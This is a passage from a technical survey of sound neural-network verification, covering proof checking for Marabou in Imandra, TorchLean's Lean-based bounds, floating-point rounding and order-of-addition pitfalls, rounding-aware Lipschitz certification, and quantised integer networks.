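If the second neuron is inactive, h₂ is 0. Multiplying equation 5 by −1 and the others by 0 gives y + h₂ − h₁ = 0, but the left side is at most −¼ + 0 − 0 = −¼.

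If the neuron is active, a₂ is 0. The multipliers −1, 1, 1, −1 and −1 give

y − 2x₂ − a₁ + a₂ = 0,

and the left side is again at most −¼. The two copies of x₁, which spoiled the IBP bound, have cancelled.

The same multipliers rule out y ≤ −δ for every positive δ, so together the two cases prove y ≥ 0. IBP could not prove this with any finite number of strips.

In general, Marabou first looks for a solution of the linear part. If it finds one that violates a ReLU constraint, it splits that ReLU into its two linear cases and repeats the process for each. It can also split the range of a single variable at a constant. The resulting proof is a tree with a list of multipliers at every leaf. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can be exponential in the number of neurons.

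### The Imandra checker

The checker goes through the tree from the top. At a ReLU split, it confirms that the ReLU belongs to the query, computes the bounds for both cases and checks both branches. At a leaf, it combines the equations and tests whether the largest value the combination can take is negative. It accepts the tree only if every test succeeds, and if one fails, it can identify the part of the proof responsible. The checker contains no simplex method and no rules for choosing splits.

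The checker calculates exactly, with numbers of any length. It accepts or rejects a leaf based on the sign of a sum, which rounding can reverse. Suppose the terms at a leaf are 2⁵³, 1, −2⁵³ and −½. Their sum is ½, so the checker must reject the leaf. In binary64, adding from left to right loses the 1 and gives −½, so a floating-point checker would accept a false proof.

A correct verdict can also come with a faulty proof. In the 2022 experiments, Marabou's verdicts were correct, but the C++ checker could not derive a contradiction at 77 leaves because Marabou's multipliers were wrong.

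Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a tree, no values satisfy the query. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the claim follows from Farkas's lemma. At a split, z is either at most 0 or at least 0, so every solution of the original query would also satisfy the bounds of at least one of the two cases. If neither case has a solution, the original query has none either.

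The theorem takes the query as given, and the query includes starting bounds on the hidden neurons as well as the network and the property. Marabou computes these bounds by passing the input box forwards through the network. If rounding moved one of them inwards, the checker could correctly prove that the query has no solution even though some input violates the property. Marabou also simplifies the query before it starts recording a proof, and no certificate covers that step.

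Marabou normally speeds up its search with shortcuts that follow from the definition of ReLU but not from the linear equations. For example, once it has established that h is positive, it can set a to 0. The Imandra program can process these shortcuts, but Desmartin and colleagues have not yet proved that it does so soundly, so they turned the shortcuts off in their experiments. They consider them essential for larger networks.

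### The cost of exact checking

The experiments used two sets of properties, one for a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles and one for networks that steer a robot. The times are averages per property.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Search by Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Check in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
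| Check in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

On these averages, the Imandra checker was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and about 900 times slower on the second. Checking a proof normally takes much less time than finding it, but here checking took almost five times as long as finding. Desmartin and colleagues left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more, so the table does not cover the largest ones.

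They suspect exact arithmetic is again only part of the reason. Faster data structures than lists might help considerably, because most entries in the equations are zero. Both checkers accepted every proof, so the experiment confirmed Marabou's results and found no error that floating-point checking had missed.

### A network defined in Lean

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks in Lean, a programming language and theorem prover. A small program in Lean, the kernel, checks every proof. Developers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to the ONNX exchange format and pass that file to a verifier. Each conversion can change the function the network computes, for example by treating the edges of an image differently, so the verifier may prove a statement about a different network from the one that was trained.

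A TorchLean network is a graph whose nodes are elementary operations, such as an affine layer or a ReLU, listed so that each node comes after its parents, the nodes whose outputs it uses. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, compute bounds and state theorems.

Let vᵢ be the value of node i and Bᵢ its box. The network computes vᵢ from the values of the node's parents with an operation fᵢ, and IBP computes Bᵢ from the parents' boxes with an interval rule Fᵢ:

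vᵢ = fᵢ(v of the parents),  Bᵢ = Fᵢ(B of the parents).

If every rule Fᵢ has the inclusion property and every input lies in its box, then

vᵢ ∈ Bᵢ for every node i.

Lean checks the proof, which is the usual induction along the list of nodes. The theorem applies wherever vᵢ and Bᵢ are defined. If a weight is missing or two dimensions do not match, the calculation stops with an error, and the theorem does not cover that node. George and colleagues also proved that TorchLean's own IBP procedure meets the theorem's conditions for the operations it supports.

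Another program can also supply the boxes. Lean then recomputes each box from the parents' boxes and accepts the supplied one only if it contains the recomputed one. For a neuron whose recomputed interval is [1.0, 1.6], Lean would accept [0.9, 1.7] but not [1.05, 1.6]. Checking supplied boxes saves no work, because the checker repeats the entire IBP calculation.

An external program is more useful for linear bounds, whose tightness depends on choices that take time to optimise. If z can have either sign, the line αz lies on or below ReLU(z) for every α from 0 to 1. For z in [−1, 1], the resulting lower bound on ReLU(z) − z/2 is −½ with α = 0 and 0, the true minimum, with α = ½. The external program can search for a good α, and Lean then recomputes the bounds with that value. The program can also mark a ReLU as always active or always inactive, but Lean accepts this only after checking it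 against the neuron's interval.

### The numbers in TorchLean's theorems

TorchLean has theorems about both real numbers and binary32. The real-number theorems treat the network as a mathematical function. For binary32, George and colleagues wrote IEEE32Exec, a Lean model that reproduces the format's behaviour bit by bit, including infinities and undefined results. They proved that each basic operation in the model returns the exact result rounded to binary32, as long as nothing overflows or becomes undefined. They also proved that the intervals produced by operations with outward-rounded binary32 endpoints contain the exact results.

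Further theorems bound the distance between the network's real-number output and its rounded output. Each operation has a bound on the error it adds and on how much it can enlarge earlier errors, and the theorems combine these bounds node by node.

Running the binary32 model is slow. In one experiment, a short search for points where a neural controller violates its stability condition took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in the model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

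George and colleagues therefore used Lean's built-in binary64 numbers for their main verification test. Lean passes these calculations to the processor, and its kernel can't check the results. The paper's outline of the interval step for an affine layer also includes no outward rounding, so rounding could have moved a bound inwards. No theorem in TorchLean rules that out.

### The networks tried

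The test used 30 properties of handwritten-digit classifiers in the VNN-COMP competition format. George and colleagues ran IBP and also CROWN, which uses linear bounds much as DeepPoly does.

| Method | Program | Properties proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with optimised α | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | external, on a CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
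| α-CROWN | external, on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

IBP has the most complete proof in TorchLean but was too loose to establish any of these properties. CROWN did better, although George and colleagues have proved its rules for only some operations. Supplying Lean with optimised values of α shortened the calculation but did not let it prove more properties. The external program proved seven more properties than Lean, but these count as TorchLean results only after Lean has checked the exported bounds.

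A smaller test used a classifier with a single affine layer that maps the 64 pixels of an 8 by 8 image to 10 scores. The classifier labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean confirmed robustness for 318 of those 349 when each input could change by at most 0.02. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. The check bounds each score separately instead of bounding the differences between scores, so some of the remaining 31 images may also be robust.

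George and colleagues applied the same approach to the controller and to networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. For the latter, TorchLean computes intervals for the network's output and its derivatives, then combines them to bound how far the network is from satisfying the equation. TorchLean can also define and run much larger kinds of models, including transformers, but its examples of these do not give verified output bounds.

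### What the user still has to trust

Both systems reduce the amount of unproved code behind a bound, but some assumptions remain.

| | Imandra checker | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | Imandra | Lean's kernel, and Lean's compiler when a checker runs as an ordinary program |
| Import of the weights | Marabou's translation of the network into a query | A Python program that converts the network and the property |
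| Number type | Exact numbers | Reals and modelled binary32 in the theorems, built-in binary64 in the main test |
| Match with the running network | Outside the theorem | An explicit assumption |

The prover is probably the smallest risk, because every other proof people write in it also tests its code. An error in importing the weights is more likely, and neither checker would detect it. If the import swaps two weights or reads a rounded decimal as an exact fraction, the proof is still valid, but for a different network. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their proof to the translation from a written specification into a query. In TorchLean, a network written directly in Lean avoids the ONNX conversion, and a theorem covers the step from a simple class of Lean programs to the graph. Weights trained elsewhere must still be imported, and no proof covers that step.

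The Imandra checker has the stronger guarantee on number types because it checks every proof in exact arithmetic. TorchLean's theorems cover rounding in more detail, but a user gets that protection only by running the slow binary32 model or intervals with proved outward rounding.

An accepted Marabou certificate applies to the real-arithmetic network, so it does not rule out a violation caused by rounding in the deployed one. TorchLean can state theorems about a binary32 network, but only as it runs in the Lean model. To extend such a theorem to a real processor, the user must assume that the processor's operations give the same results as the model's. This assumption can fail if the processor replaces very small numbers with zero, rounds only once after a multiplication and an addition, or adds terms in a different order. The proof also does not cover TorchLean's GPU routines. George and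 colleagues leave the user to establish the assumption for each combination of hardware and software, by proof or by testing.

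## Bounds for the network that actually runs

A bound can be correct for the real-arithmetic network and still exclude an output of the deployed one. A sum of four numbers is enough to show this. In binary64, adding from left to right,

1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 2,  but  2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0.

Every step of the first sum is exact, because 2⁵³ + 2 is a binary64 number. In the second sum, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³ each time the program adds a 1, so the result is 2⁵³.

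A verifier that adds in the first order makes no rounding errors, so outward rounding does not widen its interval, [2, 2]. This is the tightest possible bound on the exact sum, but it excludes the 0 that a network returns when it adds in the second order. Rational arithmetic does not help, because the exact sum is 2 in every order. Szász and colleagues point out that verifying in exact arithmetic solves the problem only if the deployed network also computes exactly.

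The interval depends on the order too:

| Order of addition | Result in binary64 | Outward-rounded interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ | 2 | [2, 2] |
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ + 1 | 1 | [1, 3] |
| 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 − 2⁵³ | 0 | [0, 4] |

All three intervals contain the exact sum, but only the last contains all three computed results.

The user rarely chooses the order in which a neuron adds its products. According to Szász and colleagues, the order depends on the hardware, the software libraries, their optimisations and the number of inputs that the program processes together. On parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next, so the same input can give different outputs. Szász and colleagues therefore define the deployed network's output for an input as the set of all results that have a chance of occurring. A bound is sound for the deployed network if it contains all of these results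 for every storable input in the region.

### When intervals cover the deployed network

Szász and colleagues prove two propositions about sums of stored numbers, which every affine neuron computes. In both, the verifier uses outward rounding and the same number format as the network.

The interval always contains the exact sum, whichever order the verifier adds in (Proposition 6.1). If that order gives the smallest result the deployed program can produce, the lower endpoint is a sound bound for that program. The same holds for the largest result and the upper endpoint. If the program always adds in one known order, that order gives both its smallest and its largest result, so an interval computed in that order is sound for the deployed network.

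The proof uses the fact that rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then

▽(a + c) ≤ the rounded value of x + y ≤ △(b + d),

whether the processor rounds to nearest, up, down or towards zero. Repeating this at each addition shows that the interval contains the program's result at every step. The same argument works for multiplication and ReLU, so it extends to a whole network if the verifier knows every step.

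The verifier needs the number format as well as the order of operations, as the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ showed. It also needs any departures from standard rounding. For example, if a processor replaces extremely small results with zero, an interval with a tiny positive lower endpoint excludes that zero.

If the verifier is also given the rounding mode, it can round both endpoints exactly as the network rounds its results, as in the 2025 theorem on floating-point networks, so it doesn't need to round outwards. The resulting interval may exclude the exact sum, but it contains every value the deployed network can return.

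Proposition 6.2 covers programs that may add in any order. For each fixed rounding mode, some numbers and order of addition give an interval that excludes a result the program could return. The proof uses 1 + 1 + 2⁵³, where the interval is the single number 2⁵³ + 2. A program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the 1s one at a time returns 2⁵³ if it rounds to nearest, down or towards zero, and 2⁵³ + 4 if it rounds up.

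By Proposition 6.1, a verifier could still get a sound lower endpoint by adding the numbers in the order that gives the smallest result. Sorting the numbers does not reliably find that order. Suppose a program adds 2⁵³ and three copies of 1.25, rounding to nearest. If it starts with the largest number, it rounds each addition up and returns 2⁵³ + 6. If it starts with the small ones, it gets 3.75 and then returns 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard in general, because Kao and Wang proved in 2000 that a very similar problem is.

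Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers, and each missed some behaviour of a deployed network. Jia and Rinard had already warned that users who need sound results have few choices, especially if they run their networks through accelerated libraries.

### GPUPoly's claim to cover every order

Müller and colleagues claim that GPUPoly's bounds are sound for the real-arithmetic network and also contain all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. Their reason for the second claim is that GPUPoly widens the terms of every sum, a technique from a 2004 paper by Antoine Miné.

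Szász and colleagues prove that this kind of widening does not cover every order of addition. Their example for rounding to nearest consists of nine ones and 2⁵³. If the verifier adds the ones first, the lower endpoint rounds down from the exact total, 2⁵³ + 9, to 2⁵³ + 8. Miné's technique then lowers it by a few units, but it stays above 2⁵³. A program that starts with 2⁵³ loses all nine ones and returns exactly 2⁵³.

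The widening is too small because it depends on the verifier's order of addition. In that order, 2⁵³ takes part in only one addition, so the verifier allows for one rounding error at that magnitude. The deployed program adds to a number of that magnitude nine times and makes a rounding error each time.

For the lower endpoint, GPUPoly moves each term down to the next storable number, so 2⁵³ becomes 2⁵³ − 1 and each 1 becomes a number just below 1. If it added the ones first, the total would be slightly less than 2⁵³ + 8, and the lower endpoint would round down to 2⁵³ + 6. GPUPoly too would therefore exclude the result 2⁵³.

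Szász and colleagues dispute a similar claim in the manual of ERAN, the collection of verifiers that includes GPUPoly. They tested four other verifiers from that collection, but not GPUPoly itself. Müller and colleagues cite Miné's paper for the widening but do not prove that it covers every order. The counterexample refutes the general claim, but it relies on terms of vastly different sizes. The widening may be sufficient for sums whose terms are similar in size, but neither paper settles this.

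The Szeged group has since announced two verifiers meant to solve the problem, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. In slides from February 2026, *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2026) reports an algorithm that accounts for the order of addition and says that only this algorithm bounds the behaviours the other verifiers missed. The work was then being prepared for publication. The slides give neither the algorithm nor any running times, so it is too early to judge how tight the bounds are or how large a network the two programs can handle.

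### A rising function that sometimes falls

Rounding can also break the rule for rising functions, which bounds f on [a, b] by f(a) and f(b). Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of softsign, an activation function that costs less to compute than a sigmoid:

softsign(x) = x / (|x| + 1).

On real numbers this function always rises. In binary32, softsign(15) is 0.9375, but the softsign of a slightly larger number, about 15.00000286, is 0.93749994.

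The larger input is 15 + 3·2⁻²⁰. Adding 1 gives 16 + 3·2⁻²⁰, which lies halfway between two binary32 numbers because those just above 16 are 2⁻¹⁹ apart. The tie rule rounds it up to 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰. The numerator has therefore grown from 15 by a relative amount of 3·2⁻²⁰/15 = 2⁻²⁰/5, and the denominator has grown from 16 by a larger relative amount, 4·2⁻²⁰/16 = 2⁻²⁰/4, so the quotient falls.

A verifier that runs the network's own softsign routine at the two ends of the interval from 14 to 15.00000286 gets an upper bound of 0.93749994. But the routine returns 0.9375 at 15, which lies inside the interval, so the bound is unsound for the deployed function.

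ReLU doesn't have this problem because it involves no rounding. Other increasing functions also avoid it if the program returns the exact value rounded once, since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. Softsign fails because it rounds twice, in the addition and in the division. Whether sigmoid and tanh fail depends on the mathematical library. According to Manino and colleagues, CORE-MATH returns correctly rounded values, while MUSL guarantees only small errors for most functions.

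A verifier can get a sound bound for the deployed softsign by applying the interval rules to each step of the program. On the same interval, the numerator lies in [14, 15.0000029] and the denominator in [15, 16.0000039], so the quotient lies in about [0.875, 1]. This bound is loose because the calculation treats the x in the numerator and the x in the denominator as independent. For positive x, the formula 1 − 1/(x + 1) contains x only once, so it would give a much tighter interval. But a program that uses this formula rounds differently, so its bounds need not hold for the original program.

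Another method bounds the exact function first and then adds an allowance for rounding. The two roundings together change the softsign by at most slightly more than one part in eight million. Widening the exact range by that proportion and rounding the endpoints outwards to six decimal places gives [0.933333, 0.937501]. This interval contains every value the program can return and is hardly wider than the exact range.

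### Verifying the program itself

One can also verify the program that runs the network, instead of adding rounding to a mathematical model of the network. Software verifiers already analyse C programs, including their floating-point operations. The user writes the required property into the program as an assertion, and the verifier either proves that the assertion always holds or looks for inputs that violate it. For softsign, the assertion is that softsign(x₂) ≥ softsign(x₁) whenever x₂ ≥ x₁, and the pair of inputs near 15 is a counterexample.

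Manino and colleagues collected 912 such programs in a benchmark called NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The smallest contain a single mathematical function, and the largest contain whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers know the correct answer for each program in advance, either because they designed the program to have that answer or because they checked every possible case. Checking every case is possible for a function of one binary32 number, which has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

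Eight software verifiers ran with the settings their developers had chosen for a 2024 competition. On average, they gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the other 86% or so. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. One possible cause was that they lacked descriptions of functions such as tanh, but supplying the code for these functions improved the results only slightly.

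Roughly one in five of the answers that the verifiers did give was wrong, so modelling floating-point operations does not by itself make a verifier trustworthy. Even a correct proof applies only to the C program as written, and does not cover the same network run through an optimised library that adds numbers in a different order.

### False certificates at tiny distances

How much rounding matters depends on its size relative to the margin in the proof. The Lipschitz test usually has a large margin because it assumes the steepest possible change everywhere, but Murray shows that this margin is not enough to absorb the rounding errors.

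Murray looked for false certificates, in which the Dafny checker certifies an input as robust up to some distance but the deployed network classifies another input within that distance differently. Murray found them for all three normally trained image classifiers. In binary32, they occurred only at distances between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. The distances were larger in the less precise 16-bit format, from about 4·10⁻⁴ to 9·10⁻³, and at most 5·10⁻¹⁵ in binary64.

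These distances are far smaller than those normally used to certify images. Murray searched for false certificates at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, using images with 8-bit pixel values, and found none for these three networks. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in such networks are tiny, and most images pass the test by a wide margin.

Someone who chooses a network's weights can increase the effect enough to produce false certificates at the usual distances. The Dafny checker cannot distinguish such a network from an ordinary one, because it never examines the rounding errors. A guarantee for the deployed network therefore needs a bound on those errors.

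### Adding the rounding error to the Lipschitz test

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. In binary32, 2²⁴ + x rounds to 2²⁴ when x = 1, but to 2²⁴ + 2 when x is the next binary32 number above 1. The input changes by about 10⁻⁷ and the output by 2, so a Lipschitz constant for the rounded function would have to be about 17 million, whereas the exact function has slope 1.

Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-arithmetic network and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let m(x) be the exact lead of the winning score over a rival at the input x, and let m̂(x) be the lead between the scores that the deployed network computes. Let E₀ be a bound on the difference between m and m̂ at x itself, and E₁ a bound on that difference at every input within ε of x. For any storable input x′ within ε of x,

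m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁ ≥ m(x) − L·ε − E₁ ≥ m̂(x) − E₀ − L·ε − E₁.

The first step passes from the deployed network to the exact one, the second applies the Lipschitz constant, and the third returns to the deployed network. So the rival cannot catch up at any x′ if

m̂(x) > L·ε + E₀ + E₁.

The old test was m > L·ε. The new test needs two error terms because the program computes the lead at x but has to guarantee it at x′, and the calculations at both points involve rounding.

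To find E₀ and E₁, Murray follows two quantities through the layers. One is r, an upper limit on the length of the list of exact values in a layer. The other is D, an upper limit on the distance between that list and the one the deployed network computes. They start from r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and D₀ = 0, because the deployed network receives the input without rounding. For a ReLU layer with weights W, biases b and n inputs,

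rⱼ = ‖W‖·rⱼ₋₁ + ‖b‖,
Dⱼ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖)·Dⱼ₋₁ + κ‖|W|‖·rⱼ₋₁ + u‖b‖,  with κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1,

plus a minute allowance for numbers too small to store at full precision. Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in binary32, and |W| is again the weights without their minus signs. The first term of Dⱼ says how much the layer can enlarge the earlier errors. The others are the layer's own errors, which grow with the size of the numbers it handles.

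At the output, the two scores have separate rounding errors that need not cancel. If d is the difference between their rows of weights and s is the sum of the rows' absolute values, the error in the lead is at most

(‖d‖ + κ‖s‖)·D + κ‖s‖·r,

plus small terms for the biases. This formula gives E₁. Starting again from r₀ = ‖x‖ gives E₀.

For the two classes with scores ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the exact test certified the input (½, ½) for every distance below ½. For ε close to ½, the formulas give E₀ ≈ 10.2u and E₁ ≈ 17.5u, which add up to about 1.7·10⁻⁶ in binary32. The new test is therefore 1 > 2ε + 0.0000017, which certifies distances up to about 0.499999.

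All these formulas assume that no number grows too large for the format. The program checks this layer by layer, using r and D to bound the largest sum that can occur anywhere in the region. It does not certify an input if a sum might overflow.

### Any order, at a price

For the network's own sums, Murray uses the same error bound as in Gram iteration, which holds for every order of addition. With the terms 1, 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, the absolute values sum to about 2⁵⁴, and the factor (1 + u)⁴ − 1 is about 4·2⁻⁵³ in binary64. The error is therefore at most about 8, so every computed result lies roughly between −6 and 10. This interval includes the results 0, 1 and 2 but is much wider than necessary.

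The difficulty that Szász and colleagues describe is in finding the tightest bound, the smallest result over all orders of summation, which may be NP-hard. Computing a looser lower bound that holds for every order takes one pass through the terms. In an ordinary network the terms are much closer in size, and this bound can be tight enough to use.

The guarantee still has limits. The machine-checked version of Murray's proof covers only sequential addition, and the extension to other orders relies on a textbook theorem. The method assumes that the program adds the bias after the products and that the activation function involves no rounding, which is true of ReLU but not of sigmoid or tanh. Murray extends the formulas on paper to processors that replace very small results with zero. The theory does not cover operations that a library merges into one or special routines for particular hardware.

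### The cost in certified inputs

Since the new test is stricter than the exact one, it certifies fewer inputs. Murray measured the difference on six networks. Three are the image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues had used to test the Dafny checker. The other three are a network for HIGGS, a particle physics task with 28 inputs, and two EMNIST networks that recognise handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for binary32 networks.

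| Network | Distance | Exact test | With rounding bound | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The last column uses an additional run of the network in binary64, which is practical when someone certifies a network before deployment. The program measures the distance between the binary32 and binary64 values in the last hidden layer, then adds the proved error bound for binary64, which is tiny. By the triangle inequality, the sum is an upper bound on the distance between the binary32 values and the exact ones.

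This measurement replaces D only at x, because the program cannot run the network at every input in the region. But the binary64 run also shows how large the values in each layer are at x. Adding the most they can change within ε gives a smaller r for the whole region, and so a smaller bound on the rounding errors.

The CIFAR-10 network loses far more certificates than the other networks. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only about one percentage point, so size does not explain the difference. The cause is the rounding bound, which grows with ‖x‖ + ε, whereas the Lipschitz term L·ε grows only with ε. For CIFAR-10, ‖x‖ + ε is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding terms are slightly larger than L·ε for CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it for EMNIST.

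Width matters less. When Murray widened the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons on the HIGGS task, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but with measurements it stayed below 1.5 points.

The number format affects the results most. In binary64, adding the rounding bound eliminated no certificates on any of the networks. In the 16-bit format, the method certified nothing because κ is no longer small. With 3,072 inputs and u = 2⁻¹¹, the bound on a neuron's rounding error can exceed the sum of the absolute values of its terms.

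The new test also rejected every false certificate that Murray's search had found. This was expected, since the theorem rules them out, but it is a useful check on the Python program, which has not been proved correct.

### Comparison with ERAN

Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, which he ran through ERAN. According to Murray, ERAN is the only other public verifier that accounts for the network's own rounding and has been demonstrated by its developers on networks of this size. GPUPoly can analyse a binary64 or binary32 network, using arithmetic of the same precision as the network. In binary32, GPUPoly's own outward rounding is so coarse that it proves almost nothing on four of the five image networks.

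Murray therefore also built a more favourable version, which computes in binary64 but widens each product by the error that would occur in binary32. This version does not fully account for the errors in binary32 additions, so its results are not sound for a binary32 network and overstate what GPUPoly could prove. The table shows the percentage of images both correctly classified and proved robust.

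| Network | Lipschitz test, exact | Lipschitz test, binary32 with measurements | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, favourable version | GPUPoly, binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
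| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly proves more than the Lipschitz test in exact arithmetic, but far less once both allow for binary32 rounding. Murray attributes this to where each method adds its allowance for rounding. GPUPoly widens every product in its analysis, and later layers enlarge all of these allowances. The Lipschitz test combines each layer's rounding errors into a single number, which grows only by the norms of the following layers.

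As in the earlier comparison with DeepPoly, the smaller region favours GPUPoly, and the way the networks were trained favours the Lipschitz test. The results may therefore differ for networks trained in the ordinary way. They also do not resolve Szász and colleagues' objection to ERAN, because Murray did not test whether GPUPoly accounts for every order of addition.

Murray's program took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while the favourable version of GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The Lipschitz method also takes 5 to 91 seconds to compute the norms, once for each image network.

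### Networks that compute with integers

All of these methods have to allow for rounding in floating-point addition. Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits into the space available. Many deployed networks have already been converted to integers, a process called quantisation, because integers take less memory and run faster. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which uses integers with an agreed scale, as a way to make verification sound for the deployed network.

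The neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 has inputs in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. If the program stores the inputs and the bias in tenths, the inputs are integers from 4 to 6 and from 1 to 3, and the bias is 5. The interval rules put the sum between 2·4 − 3 + 5 = 10 and 2·6 − 1 + 5 = 16. These endpoints are exact, so the verifier doesn't need to round them, and the program gets the same sum whatever order it adds the terms in.

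The sums must not overflow, because some processors cap a sum at the largest integer after every addition, which makes the result depend on the order of addition again. If inputs and weights are 8-bit integers between −128 and 127, each product is at most 16,384 in size. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of 131,071 such products, many more than the 3,072 in the widest neuron of the CIFAR-10 network. Interval bounds can be used to check in advance whether a sum could become too large.

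Between layers, the program usually scales the sums back to 8 bits, and this step does round. But it rounds one exact integer by a fixed rule, and a larger sum never gives a smaller result, so the endpoint rule still applies. For example, if the program divides by 4 and rounds down, the interval [10, 16] becomes [2, 4]. The verifier has to use the same scaling rule as the program, including its treatment of ties, but the order in which the program adds the terms doesn't matter.

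Interval bounds on an integer network still have the dependency problem, and they apply only to the quantised network. Because its weights differ from the original ones, a proof about the original network does not carry over without a bound on the difference between the two. Quantisation can also reduce accuracy considerably, as Szász notes. The advantage of integer arithmetic is lost if a program stores its weights as integers but converts them to floating-point numbers before multiplying, because the sums then depend on the order of addition again.
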